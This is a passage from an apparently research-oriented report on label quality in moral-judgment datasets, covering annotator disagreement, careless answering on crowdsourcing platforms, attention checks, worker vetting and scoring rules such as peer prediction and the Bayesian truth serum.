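In one item, annotators read that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and judged whether it follows that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator said it does, but all four, including him, rejected his explanation in the second round. Two said that the sentence gives only the lowest price and so leaves the question open, and all four accepted this. The fourth chose "contradiction" because the text says cents, not dollars. She later rejected her own explanation, although two of the others accepted it, so her label is an error under the researchers' rule.

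Annotators accepted 89% of their own explanations. Of the 878 different labels given to the items, 129 (about 15%) turned out to be errors. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that annotators had rejected as their own mistakes. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only labels whose explanations at least two of the other three annotators had accepted. Many items still had more than one valid label, so the method removed mistakes without forcing agreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) used the same two rounds to estimate how difficult each item was and how consistently the annotators differed from one another.

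This experiment included no moral questions, which would raise new difficulties. An annotator who rejects her earlier reason may have noticed a mistake, or she may have read a good argument for the other side and changed her mind. If she changed her mind, her first label was still a considered judgment when she gave it. Relying on approval by other annotators is riskier, because they may reject an explanation when they dislike its moral premise. The self-check is therefore better suited to moral items than the peer check. Even so, a sincere judgment can come with a poor explanation, because people can be confident that an act is wrong without being able to say why.

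The method is also slow. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item. At that rate, a dataset the size of ETHICS would take more than 42,000 hours.

### The evidence each method needs

| Method | What it estimates | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Annotators' error rates and the probability of each label | Several annotators per item and many items per annotator |
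| MACE | How often each annotator guesses | The same, but with fewer quantities to estimate |
| Entropy | How mixed an item's labels are | Several people answering the same question about each item |
| Silhouette | Whether a label fits similar texts | Texts and labels, even with one label per text |
| Annotator layer | What a particular person would answer | Annotators' identities and many labels from each |
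| VariErr | Whether people stand by their reasons | Written reasons and a second round |
| Retesting | Whether people repeat their own answers | Repeated items |

Collecting many labels per person can require a great deal of work from each annotator. Ren and colleagues averaged more than 5,000 tweets per annotator. In a typical crowdsourced project, some workers label only a few dozen items, too few even for a simple accuracy estimate. If a worker's true accuracy is 0.6 and she labels 20 items, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.81. Her weight in the Dawid–Skene vote would range from about −0.5 to 1.5, so chance could decide whether the model counts her votes for or against the answer she gave.

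More labels make these estimates more precise but don't show why someone disagrees. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues suggest adding control items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree about them. The careful minority annotator from the earlier example would get about 95% of these items right, while someone tossing a coin would get 50%. A team could use the control items to decide whose answers to keep, then leave those people's answers to contested items unchanged. As with the easy kidney pairs, this won't catch everyone who skims.

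### What remains in dispute

Supporters of the two approaches agree more than their starting assumptions suggest. Weber-Genzel and colleagues hold that annotators can differ for valid reasons and also make errors, and that researchers can want clean data while respecting variation. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, warn that few people will adopt it unless researchers find ways to ensure quality without discarding disagreement.

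Perspectivists disagree among themselves about where sincere differences come from. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that a better task design could resolve from disagreement that follows annotators' identities, such as their party, race or gender. For the second kind, it recommends modeling the full range of answers. Researchers can test whether answers follow identity, and a match suggests sincere disagreement, since careless clicking is unlikely to line up with party membership. But a person can hold an unusual moral view that has nothing to do with her demographic group, so an answer that doesn't fit a demographic pattern isn't evidence of a mistake. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which age, gender, education and sexual orientation did not effectively predict disagreement on their own.

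The practical objection to strong perspectivism is that many uses require one answer. A content filter has to remove a comment or leave it up. Several researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues believed their items were genuinely ambiguous, but still needed a single label for the next stage of their work. A perspectivist can reply that this is a reason to choose an answer once the purpose is known, not while building the dataset. A filter for a children's site might remove anything a fifth of annotators find unacceptable, while a political forum might require a large majority. Neither rule is possible if the dataset contains only the majority label.

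The hardest disagreement is about what to do with a suspicious answer when nobody can tell whether it is sincere. Keeping it may train a model on careless clicking as if it were moral diversity, while deleting it may remove a minority's opinion and make the population look more united than it is. Keeping it is easier to undo, because if a team publishes every answer with an anonymous annotator number and flags the ones it suspects, other researchers can still apply a filter or try a better one later. Few teams do this, and when Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues asked for unfiltered data from projects that had removed spammers, the removed answers had often been lost.

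## Low-effort answering and what it does to moral labels

Careless answers often aren't random. In the datasets that Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested, most of the known spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's. Some shortcuts lower agreement between annotators and others raise it, so the damage to moral labels depends on which shortcuts annotators take.

### How people save effort on a question

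*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) divides careful answering into four steps. A respondent interprets the question, searches her memory for relevant information, combines it into one judgment, and picks the option that best expresses that judgment. For the wallet item, she would notice that the cash is in a wallet, think of the owner and the chance of returning it, weigh these considerations, and choose "wrong" or "not wrong".

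In *weak satisficing*, she goes through all four steps but less thoroughly. She may think of the owner and stop there. In *strong satisficing*, she reads superficially, skips the memory search and the judgment, and picks an answer she expects the researcher to find reasonable. She may look for a cue in the wording that points to an answer she could defend if asked. If she finds none, she picks arbitrarily. Rettig and Blom (2024) add that people who answer surveys online can skip even the first step.

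Annotators can save effort by clicking the same option on every item or, less obviously, by taking the first category that seems to fit. Krosnick explains that people tend to look for reasons in favor of whichever option they are considering, and most options on a sensible list have something in their favor. In the studies he reviews, whenever the order of a written list of categories affected people's choices, they chose the early options more often. A comment that calls drugs a poison could be about care or purity, so a form that always lists care first will probably collect more care labels.

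Annotators can also save effort by relying on keywords. One who marks purity whenever she sees "disgusting" can defend the label by pointing to the word. Another shortcut is to choose a safe answer. Krosnick's examples are the midpoint of a scale and "don't know", and the nearest equivalent in a coding task is "not moral". That label is correct for most comments in an ordinary sample, so it rarely looks suspicious. Choosing it also ends the task sooner if the form asks follow-up questions only about moral comments.

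Annotators can also agree with whatever statement or label they are shown. Across ten studies that Krosnick summarizes, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. This tendency may have contributed to the high agreement in parts of JETHICS, where annotators checked a proposed label.

### Why annotators do it

According to Krosnick, people are more likely to satisfice when the task is difficult, when they are less able to do it, and when they have little motivation to do it well. Long scenarios and unfamiliar categories make a task harder. Motivation depends on whether the topic matters to the person, whether she thinks her answers will be useful, and how tired she is. Ability includes having thought about the topic before. Someone who decided long ago that kicking a dog is wrong can give a considered answer in a second, so speed alone doesn't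 show that a moral verdict is careless.

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. Krosnick cites a 1927 study in which the order of the options had more influence as respondents grew tired, and a later one in which it had no more influence near the end of a questionnaire. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) bases that conclusion on five surveys with 15,159 participants. Emotional content also seems to make little difference. *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?* (Anson, 2024) reports an experiment in which three emotionally charged political questions raised satisficing by about one percentage point. But these were surveys, and a coder labeling 9,000 comments may tire in ways that a survey doesn't reveal.

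Paying people by the task gives them a direct reason to hurry. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) describes a survey, run on several platforms, that paid crowdworkers $0.96 for an estimated eight minutes of work, or $7.20 an hour. The median Prolific participant took over ten minutes and so earned about $5.50 an hour. Someone who finished in three minutes, the least time the researchers thought was needed to read every question, earned $19.20 an hour. Higher pay may help. The paper cites a study in which it improved the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk, but also an early study in which personality scales were about as reliable as in person even when workers received as little as one cent.

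*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, describes other pressures on data workers. The union and the organization TechEquity surveyed 160 workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The report also covers unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. A union survey may attract dissatisfied workers, and most of the respondents work for contractors rather than on Mechanical Turk. Still, the conditions they describe would lead even a conscientious person to look for shortcuts.

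Workers on crowdsourcing platforms also have to protect their approval ratings. Douglas and colleagues followed standard practice and admitted only crowdworkers who had completed at least 100 surveys with an approval rating of 95% or higher. A worker whose first 100 submissions include six rejections loses access to every study with this requirement.

In academic research, however, rejections are rare. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined more than 700,000 Prolific submissions in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. Researchers had approved about 99.7% of those with a payment decision. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that universities usually expect researchers to pay everyone who completes a study, whatever the quality of the answers. Careless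 workers can therefore keep high approval ratings. The fear of rejection may still influence honest workers, who can't know how strict a requester will be.

### What workers control and what designers control

Workers decide whether to read an item and whether to answer honestly, but task designers set the pay, time limit, training and wording. In the union's survey, 87% of workers said they were regularly assigned tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A mistake on such a task can look like carelessness even if the worker tried hard.

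Harvey and colleagues interviewed researchers who mostly saw annotators' errors as good-faith mistakes caused by tiredness or overreliance on simple rules. Much of the published research, however, is about workers who try to game the task. An annotator who adopts a keyword rule may sincerely believe they are following the manual.

Blaming participants for bad data can hide flaws in how a study was run. Webb and Tangney reported in 2022 that less than 3% of the responses in their online sample came from humans, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) reply in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers* that most of the people in the reported sample never completed the task, and that parts of the study departed from established practice.

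Designers can make careful answering easier. Krosnick cites an experiment in which answers became substantially more valid when interviewers could explain what a question meant, instead of telling respondents that it means whatever it means to them. An annotator working online often has nobody to ask. Krosnick also reports that rating scales are more reliable and valid when every point has a verbal label. For moral items, designers have to clarify the facts and the categories without suggesting a verdict.

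### Data quality by platform and year

Most measurements of careless answering come from surveys rather than labeling projects. They show that it varies widely between platforms and changes over time on the same platform. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Chmielewski and Kucker and by Kennedy and colleagues that found a notable increase in low-quality answers on Mechanical Turk from mid-2018. Other researchers found that attentiveness on Mechanical Turk fell again after the pandemic began in 2020. Mechanical Turk workers supplied labels for ETHICS and for the paired actions in Scruples. Both datasets came out in 2020, so these labels probably date from after the first decline. But Hendrycks and colleagues used a qualification test and a consensus filter for ETHICS, so the quality of ordinary survey answers is a poor guide to the quality of its labels.

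Douglas and colleagues gave the same survey to about 500 to 650 people from each of five sources: Mechanical Turk, Prolific, the survey company Qualtrics, a university's psychology students, and CloudResearch, a service that screens Mechanical Turk workers. The survey had 106 items, including five attention checks, and a short video that participants later had to identify from three descriptions. A question about government investment in green energy appeared twice, 21 questions apart.

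| Source | High-quality respondents | Identified the video | Correlation between answers to the repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 26.4% | 52.2% | 0.54 |
| CloudResearch | 62.0% | 81.8% | 0.87 |
| Prolific | 67.9% | 83.5% | 0.87 |
| Qualtrics | 53.2% | 75.0% | 0.88 |
| Students | 52.8% | 73.0% | 0.69 |

To count as high quality, a respondent had to pass at least four of the five attention checks and meet several other conditions, such as taking at least three minutes, having a location that no other participant shared, and agreeing that their data were good. On Mechanical Turk, 94% of people selected "strongly agree" when told to, but only 53% had a unique location and only 54% agreed that their data were good. The first column therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of Mechanical Turk workers clicked at random.

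The video question is easier to interpret. If everyone who watched the video remembered it and everyone else guessed among the three descriptions, about 28% of Mechanical Turk workers watched it, compared with 75% of Prolific participants. The true figures are probably higher, since some people will have watched and forgotten. CloudResearch, which screens workers from the same marketplace, did much better than Mechanical Turk, so screening can matter as much as where the workers come from.

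In the most recent large comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,200 people through ten platforms. Companies with their own panels did better on nearly every measure than hybrid networks, followed by marketplaces that combine several suppliers. Automated software completed an estimated 11 to 16% of the Mechanical Turk surveys and no more than 1% elsewhere. The automated answers looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. The researchers consider differences between human respondents a much larger problem than automation.

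Prolific has a stake in this result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the company funded the study, employs two of its authors and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't inspect. The low quality on Mechanical Turk is not in much doubt, though, because Douglas and colleagues found it without funding from any of the platforms. *Data Quality of Online and Laboratory Participant Pools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is tracking participant pools over time, but its figures are still provisional. Each round has about 200 responses per pool, so a percentage could be off by seven points, and the project will mainly detect large changes.

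Choosing the platform with the most careful workers can make the sample less representative. Cohen and colleagues cite a comparison in which Prolific and CloudResearch had better data but less representative participants, while the survey marketplace Lucid had the reverse. A platform's mix of participants can also change suddenly, as Prolific's did after a blogger recommended it in July 2021 to an audience of mostly young women. A moral dataset collected there that summer could have recorded different verdicts from one collected that spring, even if everyone answered carefully.

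### What random answers do

The simplest model of carelessness is that a share *e* of answers are coin flips and the rest are considered. If a share *m* of attentive people hold a verdict, it will appear in this share of the answers:

(1 − e)m + e/2

If 2% of people think it is fine to keep the cash from the wallet and a tenth of answers are coin flips, "not wrong" makes up 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 6.8% of answers. Only 1.8 of those 6.8 percentage points come from considered answers, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent minority comes from coin flips.

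A majority vote removes almost all of this error. With five workers per item, "not wrong" would win on less than 0.3% of such items. But at least one worker would choose it on 30% of them, compared with 10% if everyone answered carefully. Carelessness therefore harms datasets that keep every answer, as strong perspectivists recommend, more than those that publish only the majority label.

Researchers could correct for the coin flips if they knew e, but a small error in e greatly changes the estimated size of a small minority. If 6.8% of the observed answers express a view, assuming that e is 0.08 implies that 3.0% of people hold it, while assuming 0.12 implies 0.9%.

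Random answers also reduce agreement. Two answers to the same item are both considered with probability (1 − e)². Otherwise, at least one is a coin flip and they match half the time. On yes-or-no items with equally common labels, chance agreement is also one half, so

observed kappa = (1 − e)² × kappa of the considered answers

If each annotator answers 10% of items by coin flip, kappa falls to 81% of its original value, so a kappa of 0.80 would drop to 0.65. At 30%, kappa falls to 49% of its original value, and 0.80 would drop to 0.39. The drop is larger for rare categories, because coin flips add many false positives to a small number of real cases.

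| Share of coin flips | Kappa that remains if the category is in 50% of texts | In 10% of texts | In 2% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 61% | 25% |
| 30% | 49% | 26% | 7% |

If a share e of the answers is random, PABAK falls to (1 − e)² of its original value, however rare the category is. When a tenth of the answers about purity are random, PABAK keeps 81% of its value even if kappa loses three-quarters.

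The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues gives a rough estimate of e, the share of answers that are coin flips, for moral choices. Participants departed from their usual answer on about 1% of the easy pairs, which implies that at most about 2% of their answers were coin flips. At that rate, a view held by 2% of annotators would appear to be held by 3%, and kappa on balanced items would keep 96% of its value. But those participants had passed attention checks, so e is probably higher in an unscreened sample.

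### When careless people agree

Annotators who default to a safe answer can raise percent agreement. In the earlier example, two annotators each marked purity in ten of 100 texts and agreed on five of the ten, for a kappa of 0.44. Suppose each now skips reading their own random 30% of the texts and answers "no purity" for those. On average, each will mark seven texts, and they will both mark about 2.5 of the same texts. Percent agreement rises from 90% to 91% and PABAK from 0.80 to 0.82, because the annotators have fewer purity labels to disagree about. But kappa falls to 0.30, and 30% of the purity labels are lost.

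With a shared keyword rule, even kappa can rise. Suppose that half of the items in a dataset are wrong according to people's considered verdict, and that a careful annotator gives this verdict 85% of the time. A keyword rule, such as calling anything with a swear word wrong, gives it on 80% of items and errs equally in both directions. Everyone who uses the rule gives the same answer to the same item. With five annotators per item, the results are:

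| Share of answers that follow the keyword | Kappa | Majority labels that match the considered verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.49 | 97% |
| 30% | 0.51 | 93% |
| 60% | 0.64 | 84% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 80% |

A team that looked only at kappa would prefer the last row, although one in five of its labels is wrong. If 60% of answers followed the keyword, adding annotators would lower the share of correct labels from 84% toward 80%, because the majority would follow the keyword more often on items where it leads to the wrong label.

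The same thing can happen between one person's answers to different questions. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* presents an experiment with students and paid respondents that varied the survey format to change its difficulty. The researchers predicted that satisficing would make a questionnaire look more internally consistent, and according to the paper's title, it did. For example, someone who gives every question about purity the same rating will appear to have a very stable attitude to purity.

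### False minorities and false correlations

Douglas and colleagues asked participants about colorblindness and included a nonexistent "red-blue" type among the options. On Mechanical Turk, 11.4% of people failed this check, compared with 1.4% on Prolific. An attentive person has no reason to claim the condition, so careless answers alone can create an apparent group larger than many real minorities of moral opinion.

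The false minority can also seem to have a coherent outlook. Suppose that 2% of attentive people think it is fine to keep the cash, 2% think it is fine to kick a dog, and the two views are unrelated. If a tenth of all annotators flip a coin on every item, each view appears in 6.8% of answers. A quarter of the coin-flippers endorse both views, so 2.5% of all annotators do, compared with the 0.5% expected if the answers were unrelated. The correlation between the two answers is 0.33, though it is zero among attentive people.

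A researcher might conclude that some people reject ordinary morality in general, and a model that learns each annotator's habits might treat this apparent rejection as a moral perspective. The error arises because particular people account for the careless answers. If everyone instead flipped a coin on a random tenth of items, both minorities would still appear as 6.8%, but the answers would be uncorrelated.

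Only rare or very common answers produce this effect. If half of the attentive people endorse each view, people who answer by coin flip endorse them at the same rate and add no correlation. Datasets with many clear-cut items, such as ETHICS, are therefore more exposed to the effect than datasets of evenly divided dilemmas, at least before anyone filters out the stray answers.

Douglas and colleagues cite studies in which low-quality respondents strengthened established correlations, and one in which they reversed a correlation's direction. The figure of 0.33 was calculated rather than measured from moral judgments. In a real dataset, the effect's size would depend on how many annotators were careless and which shortcuts they used. Annotators who always clicked "not wrong" would produce a stronger correlation than those who answered at random, because they would endorse both views every time.

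## Checking for inattention when there is no correct answer

In ordinary labeling, a team can find careless annotators by planting items whose answers it already knows. Someone who labels a photograph of a cat as a dog probably wasn't paying attention. If a team making a moral dataset planted the wallet item and removed everyone who marked it "not wrong", it would also remove people who read the item and sincerely think that lost cash belongs to whoever finds it.

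Less controversial items only partly solve this. Suppose a team plants four items, and 5% of attentive people would sincerely disagree with the expected verdict on each. If annotators must give the expected verdict on all four and their disagreements are unrelated, the team loses about 19% of its attentive annotators. If it allows one miss, it loses only about 1%, but 31% of annotators who answer by coin toss pass, compared with 6% before. The disagreements will probably be related, though, because someone with an unusual moral outlook may reject the expected verdict on several of the items and fail under both rules.

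In their kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues used an attention check that hardly depends on moral opinion. In two of the 60 pairs of patients in each session, one patient would lose years of life from the transplant. People disagree about how much past crimes or dependents should count, but almost nobody would give a scarce kidney to someone it would harm. If a participant failed either check, the researchers dropped all answers from that session.

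This check mostly tests reading, but it isn't very sensitive. A participant who answers every pair at random passes both checks in a quarter of sessions. One who answers a fifth of the pairs at random fails in only 19% of sessions, and when she fails, the researchers also lose the answers she thought about. An attentive participant might also fail if she mistakes the minus sign for a typing error.

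### What each check can detect

An *attention check* is a question inserted to find out whether the respondent is reading. The simplest ones tell people which answer to give. For example, one check in *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures* (Lundmark, Silber and colleagues, 2023) asks respondents to select "Strongly disagree" whatever they think of the statement. An annotator's moral views don't affect whether they pass such a check. But passing requires only reading a line of text, not weighing a moral question, so an annotator can pass and still skim the scenarios.

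Other checks use absurd statements such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns" and assume that attentive people will disagree. Curran and Hauser (2019), in *I'm paid biweekly, just not by leprechauns*, had people think aloud while responding to such statements. Some gave valid reasons for the supposedly wrong answer, much more often for some statements than others. A team should therefore test each statement before using it to exclude anybody.

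Comprehension questions are closer to the labeling task. After the wallet item, a team could ask where the cash was. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's values, and a wrong answer would help identify an annotator who had confused the item with the one about the penny. The question should come after the verdict, because it draws attention to the morally relevant fact, and on a separate page, so that annotators can't look back at the item for the answer. It can't show whether someone who read the item also thought about it.

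Comprehension questions can also exclude people who are trying but read poorly. Faunalytics, a research organization that supports animal advocates, warns of this in its *Data quality assurance plan* and recommends combining such questions with other checks. The plan cites a finding that 95% of ordinary participants passed one check, compared with 8% of "farmers", who rush through surveys for the money. Even with those pass rates, if one participant in ten is a farmer, about a third of the people who fail will be ordinary participants.

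Response times can help detect inattention without extra questions. Rettig and Blom write that very fast answers are a good sign of inattention, but that researchers have struggled to find a cutoff. At 300 words a minute, a 25-word scenario takes five seconds to read, so a two-second answer is suspicious, but a six-second answer is little evidence either way. Boerstler and colleagues removed answers whose times were more than three standard deviations from the mean, a common way to handle outliers. In their second study, the mean time for the repeated pairs was 7 to 10 seconds, and the standard deviation was about as large. Three standard deviations below that mean would be a negative time, so the rule could remove only slow answers.

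Long runs of identical answers can reveal an annotator who is clicking the same button throughout. If half the items are wrong and half are acceptable, an attentive annotator will almost never give the same answer 20 times in a row. But in a corpus where purity appears in 2% of comments, a careful coder has a 36% chance of correctly answering "no purity" to any given 50 consecutive comments. Kay (2025) also describes careless respondents who avoid long runs by alternating between a few neighboring options, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", so that nobody flags them. Asking whether some actions are wrong and whether others are acceptable helps with both problems, because someone who keeps clicking "yes" will contradict herself on clear-cut cases.

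Repeated items detect random clicking if they are easy. On the easy kidney pairs, a typical participant should give the same answer twice about 98% of the time, and would therefore match on all five of five repeated pairs about 90% of the time. Someone answering at random would do so 3% of the time. On hard pairs, the chance of a match is closer to 80%, so two-thirds of conscientious participants would contradict themselves at least once. Even easy repeats do not detect participants who follow a fixed shortcut.

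*Qualification tests* check people before they start. In the test for the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues asked six questions about which moral foundation best fits a rule and one about which rule follows the instructions. Some of the expected answers are debatable, such as loyalty for "Lying is wrong" and authority for a rule against sharing medical information without permission. A worker could find both answers in the instructions, which mention lying in the definition of betrayal and privacy in the definition of authority. Someone who relied on her own understanding of the words might miss both and fail, because the pass mark was six out of seven. Failing her is reasonable for a coding task, where annotators are supposed to apply the researchers' definitions.

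A qualification test also can't show whether people stay careful afterward. Ziems and colleagues added automatic checks that rejected rules with fewer than three different words or with a two-word phrase that occurred three times. These checks block gibberish, but people can still submit the first platitude that comes to mind. A researcher therefore read every answer in a trial round and admitted workers after four correct submissions in a row. In the main round, the team inspected only the written rules, because workers who wrote good rules generally labeled the attributes sensibly too.

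### Whether failing a check means much

People who fail attention checks also tend to answer other questions badly. In *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys*, Gummer, Roßmann and Silber found that respondents who failed these items were more likely to rush, skip questions, repeat the same answer, contradict themselves and make implausible statements.

In *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022) gave Mechanical Turk workers four checks with impossible statements, such as "I work 28 hours in a typical workday". The number of checks people passed correlated at 0.67 with how well they understood two articles and at 0.59 with how consistently they answered questions with opposite wordings. These correlations are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary sample, because the researchers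 recruited many workers already known to be good or bad.

The same checks were nearly useless for detecting people who leave a survey to do something else. Researchers asked participants not to search for the answers to questions about political facts, and software recorded whether they left the survey window. A person can read every question attentively and still get the answers elsewhere, and leaving the window had a correlation of only −0.06 with the number of checks passed.

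Attentive people also fail checks on purpose. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022) estimate in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* that 61% of those who failed a check telling them which answer to select did so deliberately. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying, and more people passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check. Someone who refuses to click "strongly disagree" on command may still have considered every scenario. Excluding people who dislike being told what to answer could bias a moral dataset, since they may also judge disobedience differently from others.

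Researchers have also worried that attention checks might change people's answers to other questions by making them think more deliberately. Kung, Kwok and Brown, in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, found no sign of this in two studies with 816 participants, and neither did Gummer and colleagues in an experiment. Kung, Kwok and Brown used a management questionnaire, so the effect on moral verdicts could differ.

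The number of people a team excludes depends heavily on the checks it chooses. Cuskley and Sulik break down the exclusions in Webb and Tangney's Mechanical Turk study, which had 529 respondents. Attention checks removed 16 people, response times removed 47, and a quiz on the consent form removed 136. People often skim consent forms, so someone who failed the quiz may still have worked carefully afterward.

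Some evidence about who remains after exclusions is reassuring. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* found that performance on questions about a short practice text, which participants read before the real experiment, was modestly related to age and race but had no consistent relation to political variables. Gummer and colleagues found that excluding inattentive respondents did not change the results of their main analyses.

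But a result for a whole sample can stay almost the same while a small group's share of it shrinks. If a tenth of annotators belong to a group and a check excludes 30% of them but only 10% of everybody else, their share falls from 10% to 8%. Average verdicts will hardly change, but the group's share of the verdicts will be a fifth smaller than it should be. A team can find out whether this has happened by comparing the backgrounds and verdicts of the people it excluded with those of the people it kept. Gummer and colleagues also found that inattention partly depends on the situation in which someone takes the survey, so dropping a bad session, as Boerstler and colleagues did, is safer than dropping the person.

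### Vetting workers across studies

A single project collects little data on each worker, so some services track quality across many projects. Approval ratings are a weak measure of quality because researchers rarely reject work. Hauser and colleagues report a rejection rate of 0.5% across 40 million submissions through CloudResearch, while studies of data quality typically classify 8 to 12% of responses as poor. Workers also learn to recognize popular attention checks because researchers keep reusing them.

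CloudResearch lets researchers bar a worker from their future studies without rejecting work already done, and it looks for workers whom several researchers have barred. It also gives workers its own test surveys, drawn from a large library so that they don't see the same questions twice, and checks for technical signs such as a foreign location or software that fills in answers. By 2022 it had vetted about 165,000 workers, approving about 100,000 and blocking the rest.

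Hauser and colleagues compared approved and blocked workers with a standard sample, which required only a 95% approval rating and 100 completed tasks. Each group had about 300 people. Among other tasks, participants said how much they would pay for a soda, and the researchers counted anything above $20 as implausible. Each participant also judged one of two trolley dilemmas, where saving five people meant either pulling a lever to divert the trolley toward one person or pushing a bystander in front of it.

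| | Approved | Standard | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Reading questions correct, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Implausible price for a soda | 3% | 19% | 36% |
| Would pull the lever | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Would push the bystander | 22% | 43% | 64% |

The trolley answers show how much poor data can distort a moral result. A dataset made with blocked workers would show that most people support pushing the bystander, whereas more than three-quarters of approved workers refused. Random answering can't explain this, because it would also have pulled the lever answers toward 50%. The blocked workers may have noticed only that one death would save five, or tended to say yes to whatever action the question described.

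The participants removed by vetting may also have held different moral views. According to Hauser and colleagues, vetting seems to remove mainly inattentive and fraudulent participants from outside the United States. These people often misrepresented where they live, which is a good reason to exclude them from a study of Americans, but some of their verdicts may have been sincere. The reading scores and soda prices suggest that carelessness is the larger factor. Psychologists can treat a strong trolley effect as a sign of good data because earlier studies established the effect, but anyone collecting verdicts on new scenarios doesn't know how attentive people will answer, so they can't use the verdicts to check data quality.

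Approved workers resemble Mechanical Turk workers in general on age, income and education, but include somewhat more women (60% compared with 54%) and fewer Hispanic people (10% compared with 15%). Part of the gap in Hispanic workers may come from careless clicking on the background question, which makes small groups look larger than they are, just as it does with minority opinions. Five of the study's six authors work for CloudResearch, so the comparison isn't independent. However, Douglas and colleagues also found that CloudResearch participants passed attention checks more often than ordinary Mechanical Turk workers.

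### Scoring answers against other people's answers

Economists and computer scientists have designed scoring rules to reward careful answers when nobody knows the correct ones. In *peer prediction*, an annotator's score depends on how informative her answers are about those of other annotators. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2005. The original version required researchers to know in advance how annotators' opinions relate to each other, but later versions avoid this by using many items.

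One such version gives a bonus when an annotator agrees with a colleague on the same item, and subtracts a penalty when her answer matches the colleague's answer to a different item. Suppose everybody shares the same verdict on each action in a dataset, half of those verdicts are "wrong", and careful annotators give the shared verdict 90% of the time. Two careful annotators agree on the same item 82% of the time and match on different items 50% of the time, for an average score of 0.32. Someone who always answers "wrong" or tosses a coin matches her colleagues half the time in both cases, so she scores zero on average.

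A careful annotator who agrees with her colleagues on half the items and disagrees on the rest also scores zero, and she would have no weight in the Dawid–Skene model either.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, treats minorities more kindly. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. She scores well if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is

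ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 100 annotators judge the wallet item. Eighty answer "wrong" and 20 answer "not wrong", but everybody had predicted a split of 90 to 10. The scores are:

- "wrong": ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.12
- "not wrong": ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.69

The minority answer scores higher because twice as many people gave it as the group expected. A separate part of the score penalizes inaccurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction, −0.04 for a prediction of 90 to 10, and −0.19 for a lazy prediction of 50 to 50.

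The scoring should encourage honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping the cash will usually expect more people to share her view than those who disagree with her do. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how common her view is, so she expects her honest answer to score best. But honest annotators don't always score higher than careless ones. On the wallet item, someone who answered by tossing a coin would score 0.29 on average for her answers, while everyone who sincerely answered "wrong" would score −0.12. A team that removed low scorers after a few items could therefore remove honest annotators.

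*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which items they recognized from a list of brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were invented. Claims to recognize an invented item scored very badly, and people whose pay depended on their scores made fewer of them. This is good evidence that the incentive can work, but the researchers could check it only because they knew which items were invented, and no such check exists for moral verdicts.

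*Collective Revelation* explains that the theory assumes people form their opinions independently and that everyone taking part knows how likely each opinion is, even if the researchers don't. Careless answers can violate the second assumption. In the earlier example, coin flips raised "not wrong" from 2% to 6.8% of answers. If people predict 2% because they are thinking only of considered opinions, "not wrong" scores 1.22 and "wrong" scores −0.05, so the rule rewards the coin flips.

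Copying violates the independence assumption and can do more damage. Suppose 30% of annotators copy "not wrong" from the same source, while the other 70% still split 80 to 20 in favor of "wrong". "Not wrong" then makes up 44% of answers. If the group had predicted 10%, "not wrong" scores 1.48 and "wrong", the majority answer among those who considered the question, scores −0.47. If everyone had predicted the effect of the copying correctly, both answers would score zero, and thinking about the question would not raise anyone's score.

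Peer prediction fails in a similar way. In the earlier example, suppose some annotators copy a source that gives the shared verdict on 80% of items. The copiers always agree with each other, so a pair of them scores 0.5, while a pair of careful annotators scores 0.32. Once copiers make up about a quarter of the crowd, they outscore the careful annotators on average. The source could be a keyword rule, another worker's answers or a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues adapt peer prediction to the chatbot case.

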